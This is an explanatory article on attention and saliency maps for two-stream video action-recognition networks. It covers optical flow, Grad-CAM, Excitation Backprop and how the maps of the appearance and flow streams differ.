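# Attention maps for two-stream video networks: what they show about the appearance and optical-flow streams

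## Two-stream networks, optical flow and attention maps

A two-stream network is a neural network that recognises human actions in video using two sub-networks. The appearance stream (also called the spatial stream) receives ordinary colour frames. The flow stream (also called the temporal or motion stream) receives optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between one frame and the next. An attention map is a heat map that marks where in such an input the evidence for a predicted action lies, and each stream can have its own. Whether the two maps show separately what the network gets from appearance and from movement depends on how researchers compute them and on what goes into each stream.

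### Recognising actions

Action recognition is the task of giving a short video clip one label from a fixed list, such as archery or brushing teeth. Three datasets recur in the work on two-stream networks. HMDB51, from 2011, has about 6,800 clips in 51 classes, most of them from films. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) has about 13,000 user-uploaded clips in 101 classes, with moving cameras and cluttered backgrounds. Kinetics, from 2017, is much larger, with 400 classes of at least 400 clips each. Each Kinetics clip lasts about ten seconds and comes from a different YouTube video. Accuracy is the percentage of test clips whose top-scoring class is correct. UCF101 and HMDB51 each have three official splits, which are different divisions of the clips into training and test sets.

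Some classes in these datasets can be recognized without motion. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* that a bicycle in the frame is enough to guess "riding a bike", and a cricket pitch is enough to guess "cricket bowling". They contrast these classes with those in Something-Something, a dataset of people handling everyday objects, where the first frame of "dropping something" looks just like the first frame of "picking something up". A heat map that peaks on the bicycle may therefore accurately show what the network relies on, even if the network has learned nothing about cycling itself.

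### Optical flow

Optical flow gives every pixel two numbers, its horizontal and vertical displacement between two frames. Suppose a hand moves three pixels to the right in front of a still wall. The flow is (3, 0) at every pixel of the hand and (0, 0) at every pixel of the wall. If the horizontal and vertical numbers are stored as separate images, the horizontal image contains a hand-shaped patch of threes on a background of zeros, and the vertical image is all zeros. These images keep the outline of the hand but lose the colour of the skin and the pattern of the wallpaper.

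An algorithm estimates these numbers from the frames, typically by assuming that a point keeps its brightness as it moves and that neighbouring points move alike. Low-quality frames therefore produce inaccurate flow. *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis* (2026) attributes the limit on its flow stream's accuracy partly to compression artefacts in the videos of UCF50, the predecessor of UCF101.

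Camera movement is the other problem. If it shifts the whole scene five pixels to the left, the wall's flow becomes (−5, 0) and the hand's becomes (−2, 0), so the wall seems to move more than the hand. A simple remedy is to subtract the average flow from every pixel. If the hand covers a tenth of the picture, the average horizontal flow is −4.7, and subtracting it leaves 2.7 on the hand and −0.3 on the wall, the same values as with a still camera. The match is exact only when the camera's movement shifts the whole picture by the same amount.

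### The original design

*Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the standard form of the network. Both streams are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and output a probability for each class. The appearance stream takes a single frame of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, so it recognises actions from a still image. The flow stream takes a block of 224 × 224 × 20 numbers. Channels 1 and 2 hold the horizontal and vertical flow from the chosen frame to the next, channels 3 and 4 hold the flow across the following pair of frames, and so on for ten pairs.

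Every channel in this stack refers to the same fixed grid of locations. A hand that moves three pixels per frame travels 30 pixels over the ten pairs, so a given location may fall on the hand in the first few channels and on bare wall in the rest. Simonyan and Zisserman also tried sampling the flow along each point's path, which follows the hand, but they kept the plain stack because it was more accurate on the first split of UCF101 (81.0 per cent against 80.2). A heat map with one value per location therefore combines ten successive moments.

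To classify a whole video, Simonyan and Zisserman sampled 25 frames at equal intervals, ran each stream on ten crops and mirror images taken around each frame, and averaged the class probabilities within each stream and then across the two. Over the three splits of UCF101, the appearance stream alone reached 73.0 per cent accuracy, the flow stream 83.7 and the average of the two 86.9. On HMDB51, the accuracies were 40.5, 54.6 and 58.0. Replacing the average of the two streams with a trained classifier raised the combined accuracies to 88.0 and 59.4. Zhu and colleagues note that this was the first time a convolutional network had matched the best hand-designed video features on UCF101.

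The flow stream was more accurate than the appearance stream, even though the appearance stream had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without that pretraining, the appearance stream reached only 52.3 per cent accuracy on the first split. A network given a stack of eleven colour frames, from which it could in principle work out the motion, reached only 56.4 per cent. With so few training videos, the network needed the motion to be computed beforehand and supplied as input.

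The two streams draw on different evidence from the same clip and make different errors. "Hammering" was the worst-performing class in UCF101. The appearance stream confused it with "head massage", which the paper attributes to the faces that fill the frame in both. The flow stream confused it with "brushing teeth", since a hand moves up and down in both.

### Later forms

Averaging the two streams' class probabilities discards all information about position. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and Zisserman (2016), in *Convolutional Two-Stream Network Fusion for Video Action Recognition*, give the example of brushing teeth and brushing hair. The flow stream can detect a hand moving back and forth at some location, and the appearance stream can detect whether that location is a mouth or hair, but only a network that matches the two by location can combine them. They therefore stacked the streams' feature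 maps at the last convolutional layer and trained a filter to combine them at each location. Accuracy on the first split of UCF101 was almost unchanged (85.96 per cent, against 85.94 for averaging), but the fused network needed little more than half the parameters. With deeper networks and fusion over time as well, the design reached 92.5 per cent over all three splits. Fusion also complicates the heat maps, because a single class score then depends on both inputs and its map has to divide the evidence between them, whereas streams that are only averaged each have their own score and map.

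Another weakness of the original network is that its ten flow fields cover less than half a second. *Temporal Segment Networks* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that divides the video into three equal segments and draws one short snippet at random from each. The same network scores all three snippets, and training adjusts it to reduce the error in their average score. The network therefore learns from the whole video while processing only a few frames. The paper also tested "warped" flow, in which an algorithm estimates the camera's movement and removes it from the flow stream's input.

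Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, went further by extending the filters themselves in time. Their network, I3D (for "inflated 3D"), starts from a network for still images and turns each square filter into a cube by repeating its weights N times along the time axis and dividing them by N. On a video made of one endlessly repeated photograph, the inflated network gives exactly the output the original gave for the photograph. One I3D network trains on 64 colour frames at a time and another on 64 flow fields, and their predictions are averaged at test time, much as in 2014.

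| Network | Test set | Appearance stream | Flow stream | Both | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two-stream | UCF101 | 73.0 | 83.7 | 86.9 | Simonyan and Zisserman |
| Original two-stream | HMDB51 | 40.5 | 54.6 | 58.0 | Simonyan and Zisserman |
| Temporal segment network | UCF101, first split | 85.7 | 87.9 | 93.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| I3D, pre-trained on ImageNet and Kinetics | UCF101 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 98.0 | Carreira and Zisserman |
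| I3D, pre-trained on ImageNet and Kinetics | HMDB51 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 80.7 | Carreira and Zisserman |
| I3D, pre-trained on ImageNet | Kinetics | 71.1 | 63.4 | 74.2 | Carreira and Zisserman |

Combining the two streams beats using either alone in every row, so the flow stream contributes something that the appearance stream lacks. On Kinetics, the ranking of the two streams reverses. Carreira and Zisserman suspected that the greater camera movement in Kinetics was the reason, and added that they often struggled to tell its actions apart from the flow alone. The amount of useful information in the flow depends on the dataset, so a finding about flow-stream maps on UCF101 may not hold on Kinetics.

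### Where the design stands in 2025 and 2026

The leading general-purpose video models no longer take optical flow as input. They are transformers, networks that cut a video into small patches and relate every patch to the others, and they learn from the frames themselves. InternVideo-Next (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) learns from unlabelled videos by filling in parts hidden during training. V-JEPA 2.1 likewise learns by prediction, from both images and videos. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 77.7 per cent on Something-Something V2, a test that cannot be solved from a still frame. The survey *Image-to-Video Transfer Learning based on Image-Language Foundation Models* (2025) lists Something-Something V2 and Kinetics-400 as the most widely adopted benchmarks. The case for flow in 2014 rested on the difficulty of learning motion from raw frames,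 which has largely gone now that models have enough video to learn from.

Flow still helps smaller models. In *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification*, Kurpukdee and Bors (2026) added a flow stream to a compact video transformer and raised its accuracy from 73.6 to 83.4 per cent on HMDB51 and from 53.4 to 56.4 per cent on Something-Something V2. The Something-Something V2 result is still about twenty points below V-JEPA 2.1. Flow is also still used to find when an action happens in a long video, as in *Improving Weakly Supervised Temporal Action Localization by Exploiting Multi-resolution Information* (2025), which takes its features from both streams of I3D. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) uses a model with a colour pathway and a flow pathway to study recognition when the usual appearance cues are missing.

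The two-stream design is perhaps best suited today to online action detection, where a system has to label the current action without waiting for later frames. In *CodecMotion-OAD*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector ranks the right moments above the wrong ones, on THUMOS'14, a dataset of sports videos. The score was 59.96 with colour frames alone, 67.56 with flow alone and 70.39 with both. They also scored two parts of the task separately, and found that adding colour frames to flow raised the score for naming the action from 91.1 to 96.5 but left the score for detecting whether any action was under way almost unchanged, at about 83.

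Optical flow is at risk of being replaced here because it takes so much computation. Sun and colleagues replace it with the rough motion vectors already stored in a video file for compression. Their method loses less than a point of precision and runs eleven times faster on an ordinary processor. *CAKE* (Hoang, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses flow only during training, to teach a colour-only network to imitate a flow-trained one. The colour-only detector scores 67.1 on THUMOS'14, compared with 72.0 for the version that still computes flow.

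### What an attention map is

Hoang and colleagues also show heat maps from the flow-trained teacher beside those from its colour-only student, to show that the student has learned about motion. Video papers typically use heat maps this way. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) remarked in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* that explanations in such papers often look like an afterthought, included to support the benchmark results.

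An attention map, also called a saliency map, is a heat map computed after training that shows how much of the evidence for a chosen output comes from each location in a particular input. One way to compute it is Excitation Backprop, which passes a probability from the output back through the network's positive weights. Learned attention consists of weights inside the network that are trained along with it and scale its features as it makes a prediction. Activation maximisation starts from noise rather than a real clip and optimises this artificial input to excite a chosen unit as strongly as possible.

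Hiley and colleagues note that, for a network that takes a block of colour frames, it is hard to tell from a heat map whether a region matters because of how it looks or how it moves. The two-stream design keeps appearance and motion inputs separate, so it is well suited to studying this problem even though the leading models no longer use it.

A reader of an attention map may want to know where the evidence is, what feature the network used there, and whether the output depends on it. If a clip shows someone brushing their teeth and the flow-stream map peaks on the hand, the map locates the evidence at the hand. It doesn't show what the network used there, which could be the back-and-forth movement, the speed, or merely the hand-shaped outline that any moving hand leaves in a flow field. Testing whether the output depends on the hand requires changing the input, for instance by blanking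 out the flow at the hand and running the network again to see whether the score for "brushing teeth" falls.

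## How a map is computed from a trained network

Most attention maps need only one forward pass and one backward pass, which is faster than blanking out each part of the input in turn. The forward pass computes the class scores and records every unit's activation (its output value). The backward pass starts from the score of one class and works back through the network's weights towards the input. The methods differ mainly in what they pass backwards and in how they treat evidence against the class.

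All methods for computing these maps rely on the layout of a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, one for each learned filter, and a high value in a channel means that its filter responded strongly at that place. A ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids by keeping the largest or the average value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine the remaining values into one score per class, and a final softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient methods usually start from a class's score rather than its probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

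### The input gradient

The simplest map shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the score S of an image I is a weighted sum of its pixel values plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight then shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

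S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the gradient, with one number for every colour value of every pixel. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds all of these numbers in one backward pass. At a ReLU, the gradient passes through only where the unit's input was positive. At a max-pooling layer, it goes to the position that held the largest value. Each pixel of a colour image has three gradient values, and the map keeps the largest of their absolute values.

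Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards its sign. Suppose a score is 2a − 3b, where a and b are two pixel values. The gradient is 2 for a and −3 for b, so the map gives them 2 and 3. Pixel b appears more important, although raising its value lowers the score. It would still get a 3 if its value were zero and it contributed nothing to the score.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, explain that a gradient map for a picture of a car shows what would make the picture more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value comes closer to showing what makes it a car. In the example, the products are 2a and −3b, which add up to the score. The products also add up to the score in a deep ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input).

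A gradient map has the full resolution of the input, but much of the detail is noise. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) compares it to white noise and says that it prevents the maps from being specific to a class in practice. Gradients are also misleading where a score has levelled off. If one bicycle wheel is enough for a near-maximal score, a slightly clearer wheel barely raises the score, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the network relies on the wheel.

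### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping gives up fine detail and works with the channels of the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to larger and more meaningful patterns such as parts of objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed it for networks with a particular ending. Global average pooling reduces each channel to a single number, and one layer of weights turns these numbers into class scores. If Aₖ(x, y) is the activation of channel k at location (x, y) and wₖ is the weight from that channel to the class, the score is, up to a constant factor, the sum of wₖAₖ(x, y) over all channels and all locations. Adding up the channels first gives a value for each location:

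M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(x, y)

This grid is the map, and its values add up to the score. Suppose one channel responds to toothbrushes and has a weight of 2 for "brushing teeth", and another responds to hair and has a weight of −1. At the mouth the activations are 3 and 0, and at the top of the head they are 0 and 2. The map then has 6 at the mouth and −2 at the top of the head, and the score is 4. In Zhou and colleagues' example photographs of actions, the maps highlighted the toothbrush for "brushing teeth" and the chainsaw for "cutting trees", rather than the people.

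The drawback is that the method works only on networks with a particular arrangement of final layers. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers (layers in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below) from standard networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The two-stream network of 2014 also has fully connected layers, so a researcher would have to rebuild both streams before using the method, and the maps would then explain the rebuilt network rather than the original.

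Grad-CAM removes this requirement. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the score with respect to the channels instead of the pixels, and average it over all Z locations of a channel to get the channel's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × the sum of ∂S/∂Aₖ(x, y) over all locations

L(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(x, y))

The first line computes the weights that replace the class weights of class activation mapping, and the second forms the same weighted sum and sets negative values to zero. In the toothbrush example, the −2 at the top of the head would become 0. Selvaraju and colleagues clip the map because negative values are likely to belong to other classes in the picture. When they left out the clipping, the error in locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent. The clipped map no longer adds up to the score, and a reader cannot tell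 a location that counted against the class from one that played no part. Negative weights still have some effect, because a channel with a negative weight can cancel a positive one at the same location before the clipping.

Averaging the gradient also discards how it varies across the picture. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 on both sides of the picture, with a gradient of 3 on the left and −1 on the right. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both sides a value of 2. Multiplying the activation by the gradient at each location instead gives 6 on the left and −2 on the right. Grad-CAM therefore marks the right side as strongly as the left, even though the right side lowered the score.

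Draelos and Carin call the location-by-location version HiResCAM. They prove that it marks exactly the locations that raise the score when it is applied to the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee. For a model that detects abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM maps suggested that the model had used the heart and the body wall to find lung problems, while HiResCAM maps showed that it had used the lungs. With global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every location of a channel, so class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map.

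A map that looks good is poor evidence that the method is accurate. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers pairs of maps, and for most classes the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and better focused on the object, even though it represented the network less accurately.

Grad-CAM extends easily to video. In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) fed a block of frames to a video transformer and computed the gradients of the "playing tennis" class score with respect to the network's internal activations. The map followed the moving rackets in one clip, but in another it highlighted the court and left out the players. The network takes only colour frames, so the first map doesn't necessarily reflect movement.

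New methods of this kind are still appearing. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on them in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*. Most of the methods keep the weighted sum of channels but change how the weights are found. Score-CAM, for example, does not use gradients. It masks the input with each channel in turn and uses the resulting class score as the channel's weight, which takes many more runs of the network. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that no weighting rule yet guarantees faithfulness while also giving fine detail, requiring little computation and working on every network.

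### Excitation Backprop

Excitation Backprop (EB) passes a probability backwards through the network instead of a gradient. The probability describes a random walk that starts at the output unit for the chosen class and moves down one layer at a time. Each step goes to one of the units that feed the current unit, and is more likely to go to a unit that was strongly active and has a large positive weight. The attention map shows the probability that the walk reaches each location of a chosen layer.

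Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, adapted the idea from a model of human vision in which a single winning unit takes all the attention at every layer. They made the choice of winner random, which turns a map of yes-or-no values into a graded one. They call a unit's probability of winning its marginal winning probability (MWP), and the non-contrastive map of these probabilities an MWP map.

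The method assumes that activations are never negative, which a ReLU guarantees. For functions with a negative lower limit, Zhang and colleagues shift the activations up until the lowest possible value is zero. The method also assumes that each unit detects some feature, and that a higher activation means more confidence that the feature is present. Without this second assumption, the rule would still produce valid probabilities, but there would be no reason to read them as evidence. Zhang and colleagues support it with studies of image networks, in which low layers respond to edges and colours and high layers to objects and body parts. Those studies provide less support for the assumption in a flow stream.

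Let i be a unit in one layer (the parent) and j a unit in the layer below that feeds it (the child). The activation of the child is aⱼ, and the weight between them is wᵢⱼ. The chance of stepping from the parent to the child is

P(j | i) = aⱼwᵢⱼ / Zᵢ if wᵢⱼ is positive, and 0 otherwise

The normaliser Zᵢ is the sum of activation times weight over all children with positive weights, so the chances add up to one. If every such product is zero, the parent passes nothing on. A child usually feeds many parents, so its total probability is a sum over all of them:

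P(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i) P(i)

The calculation starts with a probability of 1 on the chosen class and applies these two formulas layer by layer. The sums give the exact probabilities, so there is no need to simulate any walks.

Suppose a network's "basketball dunk" class has weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −1 to three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, each with an activation of 1. The weight to h3 is negative, so h3 gets no probability. The normaliser is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so h1 gets 0.6 and h2 gets 0.4. One layer down, the same rule divides each unit's probability between two places in the picture, the player's body and the hoop. Unit h1 passes 0.9 of its probability to the body and 0.1 to the hoop, and h2 passes 0.1 to the body and 0.9 to the hoop. Unit h3 has the same split as h1 but no probability to pass on.

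| Hidden unit | Weight | Probability | Passed to the body | Passed to the hoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| h2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| h3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The map therefore gives the body 0.58 and the hoop 0.42. These values depend on the activations as much as on the weights. If h2 had an activation of 3, its product would be 1.2, compared with 0.6 for h1. The probabilities would then be two thirds for h2 and one third for h1, and the hoop would have a higher value than the body.

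The weight of −1, however, has no effect on the map. With a weight of −100, or with no connection to h3, the body would still get 0.58 and the hoop 0.42. The score, leaving out any bias, is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0 in the example, but it would be 1 without h3 and −99 with a weight of −100. An EB map shows how the supporting evidence is distributed. It adds up to one even for a class to which the network gives a very low score, unless some probability is lost at a parent with no active supporting children.

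Montavon and colleagues note that the EB rule is a special case of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the class score itself among the units below. The general rule has two parameters, α for positive weights and β for negative (inhibitory) ones, with α − β = 1. EB uses α = 1 and β = 0. Using α = 2 and β = 1 would also send negative relevance through the inhibitory weights. Montavon and colleagues report that this worked well on one image network, but that the EB setting was more stable on GoogleNet, a deeper one. Leaving out inhibitory weights is therefore a choice made for stability rather than a mathematical requirement.

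### Passing probability through each kind of layer

Convolutional, fully connected and average-pooling layers all compute weighted sums, so EB applies the two formulas to them directly. A unit in a convolutional layer receives input from a small patch of the layer below, across all its channels, and its probability spreads over that patch. Patches overlap, so each lower unit collects probability from several parents. Zhang and colleagues write the step for a whole layer as

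P(lower) = a ⊙ (W⁺ (P(upper) ⊘ (W⁺ᵀ a)))

where a is the list of activations in the lower layer, W⁺ holds the weights with all negative ones replaced by zero, ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of W⁺, and ⊙ and ⊘ multiply and divide element by element. Read from the inside out, the formula first runs the layer forward with positive weights only, which produces the normalisers. It then divides each parent's probability by its normaliser, runs the result backwards through the same weights and multiplies by the lower activations. Standard software already contains the forward and backward operations, so the method takes only a few lines of code.

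A ReLU has one input for each output, so the probability passes through unchanged. A unit with an activation of zero receives none, because its product in the formula is zero. In max pooling, all the probability goes to the unit that held the largest value. Montavon and colleagues prefer to divide it in proportion to the activations in the neighbourhood, so that a tiny change in the input cannot move the whole share from one unit to another. Some older networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each activation according to its neighbours. EB skips the rescaling and passes the probability through unchanged.

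The result at the chosen layer is a probability for each channel at each location. Adding up the channels at each location gives the two-dimensional map, which software then enlarges to the size of the input. The map therefore does not show which features contributed at a location. If one channel at the hoop responds to the round rim and another to the net, the map contains only the sum of their probabilities.

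### Why the pass stops before the input

The formula for P(j | i) does not give valid probabilities at the input, where values can be negative. Image networks usually subtract the average colour from every pixel, which makes dark pixels negative, and optical flow is negative wherever something moves left. Suppose a first-layer unit has two inputs, −2 and 3, each with a weight of 1. The products are −2 and 3, and the normaliser is 1, so the formula would give probabilities of −2 and 3.

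When inputs are negative, negative weights can also excite a unit. For example, a filter that detects leftward movement can have a weight of −1 on horizontal flow, so a flow of −3 contributes +3. EB would discard that contribution because the weight is negative, even though it excited the unit. Zhang and colleagues therefore end the pass at an intermediate layer, which comes after at least one ReLU.

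A different rule for the last step makes it possible to go further. Montavon and colleagues give one rule for pixel values with known upper and lower limits and another for arbitrary real numbers. The second divides a parent's share in proportion to the squared weights. Squaring the weights removes the problem of signs, but this rule also leaves the input values out of the formula. Within the patch that feeds a given unit, a motionless wall would therefore get as large a share as a moving hand if the weights on them were equal.

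### Choosing a layer

Every method except the input gradient requires a choice of layer, and the choice changes the map. For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, cells are 32 pixels wide in a deep layer with a 7 × 7 grid, 16 pixels wide in a 14 × 14 grid, and 4 pixels wide in a 56 × 56 grid. A hand 30 pixels across spans about one cell in the coarsest grid and about eight in the finest. Enlarging a coarse map makes it look smooth without adding information. Each unit in a deep layer also depends on an area of the input much larger than its own cell, so the evidence may lie some distance outside the highlighted patch.

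Shallow layers locate things more precisely, but their units respond to edges and textures that many classes share. How much this matters depends on the method. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) computed maps at different depths of two image networks and scored them with the pointing game. This test counts a hit when a map's highest point falls on the labelled object. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.6 per cent.

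| Method | Best layer in ResNet-50 | Score | Best layer in VGG16 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Second of four stages | 83.9 | Last convolutional layer | 86.6 |
| Grad-CAM | Last stage | 90.3 | Last convolutional layer | 86.6 |
| Non-contrastive EB | Last stage | 84.5 | Last convolutional layer | 77.5 |

Grad-CAM depends most heavily on the last layer. At most earlier layers of ResNet-50, it did worse than pointing at the centre of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, which gives every location the same channel weights. The map can then vary between locations only through the activations, which in early layers respond to a cat and a dog alike. The scores in the table measure how well a map finds the object, not how well it shows what the network used. If a network recognises tennis by the court, a correct map would miss the players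 and score badly.

EB is less sensitive to the depth of the chosen layer because it follows the activations through every layer. Zhang and colleagues tested the contrastive form, which subtracts a map for "not this class", at several layers of GoogleNet. Its accuracy hardly differed between grids of 56 and 14 cells along the shorter side, and fell only slightly at 7. After testing on held-out images, they chose a fairly early pooling layer for GoogleNet and a later one for VGG16.

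A sharp map from a shallow layer can be misleading. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) describes a version of Grad-CAM that takes absolute values when it combines the channels. Its maps show clear outlines at every layer, but in the early layers they outline whatever stands out in the image, regardless of the predicted class. LayerCAM, a later method reviewed by Eshghi and colleagues, keeps the positive gradients at each location and merges maps from several depths to combine the detail of shallow layers with the class information of deep ones. This helps outline objects, but it is weaker evidence that the network used those outlines to choose the class.

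Combining layers doesn't help every method. Rebuffi and colleagues tried several ways of weighting the layers, and the best of them raised the score of gradient times activation on ResNet-50 from 90.2 to 91.2 per cent. For non-contrastive EB, the best combination scored 83.1, while the best single layer scored 84.5.

Changing the layer does not make the non-contrastive EB map specific to its class either. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the maps for the classes that VGG16 rated most and least likely, across 1,000 photographs, and found a correlation close to 1 at every layer. The dunk example shows how this can happen. A class "layup" with weights of 0.5 to both h1 and h2 would give the body 0.50 and the hoop 0.50, close to the dunk's 0.58 and 0.42, because both classes send their probability through the same two units. *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods also produce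 nearly identical maps for different classes, and that the later variants of Grad-CAM have not solved the problem.

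## Maps for the appearance stream and for the flow stream

Maps for both streams are computed by the same rules, but the inputs differ so much that the maps have to be read differently. An appearance-stream map marks places in one picture, while a flow-stream map marks places in a stack of ten flow fields. The flow-stream map usually does not show which of the ten fields contained the evidence or which way anything was moving.

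### One frame and ten flow fields

The appearance stream of the original network is an image classifier, so every method described above works on each frame as it would on a photograph. Because the stream processes each frame alone, a video scored from 25 frames has 25 separate maps, and shuffling the frames would leave every map unchanged. If the highlighted region follows a hand from one frame to the next, that is only because the hand has moved in the picture.

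In the flow stream, each first-layer filter computes a weighted sum over a small square of locations and all 20 channels, producing one number per location. Suppose the stack had only two channels, the horizontal flow at an earlier and a later moment, and a filter had a weight of 1 on each. The filter would output 3 both for a hand that moves three pixels to the right and then stops (3 + 0) and for a hand that waits and then makes the same movement (0 + 3). If the network had only this filter, every later activation would be the same in both cases, and so would the map.

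Other filters can separate the two cases. With weights of 1 and −1, the sums are 3 and −3, and the ReLU turns −3 into 0. The network can therefore learn to distinguish both order and direction, but a map from a later layer shows neither. Filters for rightward and leftward movement both have positive activations when they respond, and the map combines the channels at each location into one value. A peak on the hand means that something in the ten flow fields near the hand supported the class.

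The time such a map covers depends on how the researcher built the stack. The ten fields of the original network span less than half a second. The network in *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis* also takes ten fields, but computes them between neighbouring frames in a sample of 16 spread evenly over the clip. In a clip of 180 frames, the sampled frames are about twelve frames apart, so a single map covers most of the clip.

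### Reaching a single moment or direction

A method has to go back to the input channels to recover the moment and the direction, as the input gradient does. The flow stream has 20 input values at each location, so the gradient yields 20 maps, a horizontal and a vertical one for each of the ten moments. The usual last step keeps only the largest absolute value across the channels, which merges the maps, so a researcher who wants the moment has to skip it.

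Gradients can also be traced back to the inputs when a network fuses its streams. *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (2018) does this from a chosen unit to both the flow and colour inputs. It uses the gradients for activation maximisation, changing the two inputs step by step until they excite the unit, rather than to explain a real clip. The calculation still gives a separate derivative for every flow channel.

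Signs also carry information in the flow stream that they lack in a colour image. A gradient of 2 on a horizontal channel means that faster movement to the right would raise the score. Gradient times input is then 6 for a hand moving right by 3 and −6 for a hand moving left by 3. It leaves still regions, such as a motionless wall, blank because their flow is 0, while the plain gradient may mark them.

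This works only if zero stands for "no movement", which depends on how the flow was stored. Researchers often save flow fields as ordinary images with values from 0 to 255. The heterogeneous two-stream network cuts off displacements beyond 20 pixels in either direction and converts the rest by

stored value = (flow + 20) / 40 × 255

A still pixel becomes 127.5 and a movement of 3 pixels becomes about 146.6. The network's preprocessing then subtracts 127.5, leaving 0 for the still pixel and about 19.1 for the moving one. Without the subtraction, the still wall would have an input of 127.5 and could dominate the product. The cut-off makes movements of 20 and 25 pixels identical, so no map can show whether the network would have treated them differently.

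Methods that trace a prediction back to the input tend to be poor at locating things. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) used the pointing game on UCF101-24, a subset of UCF101 with boxes drawn around the actors, and allowed a seven-pixel margin around each box. For the R(2+1)D network, the plain gradient scored 31.8 per cent and gradient times input scored 15.7 per cent. The networks in this test take colour frames, and a flow field has far less fine texture than a photograph, so the scores for a flow stream could be quite different.

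Blanking out channels is slower but simpler. A researcher can set the two flow channels for one moment to zero, run the network again and record how far the score falls, which takes ten extra runs for ten moments. However, zeroing the channels can make a moving hand appear to freeze for a single frame and then move on. This is unlike anything in the training videos, so some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar input. Excitation Backprop and Grad-CAM cannot show the effect of each moment separately, because they stop at a layer where the channels have already been mixed.

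### Scaling, backgrounds and camera movement

Two researchers who use the same method and the same layer can still produce quite different pictures, depending on how they scale the maps. Most software divides each map by its own highest value before colouring it. If the appearance map peaks at 8 and the flow map at 0.2, this gives both maps a bright red peak, whereas dividing both by 8 leaves the flow map almost blank. Neither scaling is simply correct, because separately trained networks may produce scores of different sizes. Excitation Backprop has this problem by design, because each stream's map adds up to one however little that stream contributes to the final decision.

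A pair of maps therefore can't show which stream matters more. Another approach is to have the network learn a weight for each stream. One version of the heterogeneous two-stream network does this, and its learned weights were 0.507 for colour and 0.493 for flow on UCF11, a set of 1,600 videos in 11 classes, and 0.554 and 0.446 on UCF50. The near-equal weights on UCF11 are doubtful evidence that the streams contribute about equally there, although the paper takes them as direct evidence. The weights multiply feature vectors that may differ in size, and the flow stream alone reached only 49.7 per cent accuracy on UCF11, against 95.9 for the appearance stream. Adding flow with these weights raised the accuracy by about one point on each dataset.

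The image under a flow-stream map also affects how viewers read it. If the map lies over a colour frame, a viewer who sees a red patch on a face or a barbell may conclude that the network recognised it, although the flow stream never received colour or texture. A flow image is closer to what the network processed. Simonyan and Zisserman display the horizontal and vertical components as two grey images, with positive values light and negative values dark, so a viewer can see the direction of motion. But a flow image shows only one of the ten moments in the input, and by the last one a moving hand may be 30 pixels from its position in the image.

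Camera movement changes the flow stream's map because a pan gives the whole background flow, and the stream can respond to it anywhere. Tran and Cheong (2017), in *Two-stream Flow-guided Convolutional Attention Networks for Action Recognition*, removed this movement by fitting a homography, a transformation relating two views of a flat scene, to each pair of frames. A homography can handle zooming and tilting as well as a plain shift. On the first splits, the accuracy of their flow stream rose from 83.1 to 84.6 per cent on UCF101 and from 50.7 to 55.8 per cent on HMDB51, where many clips have more complex camera movement.

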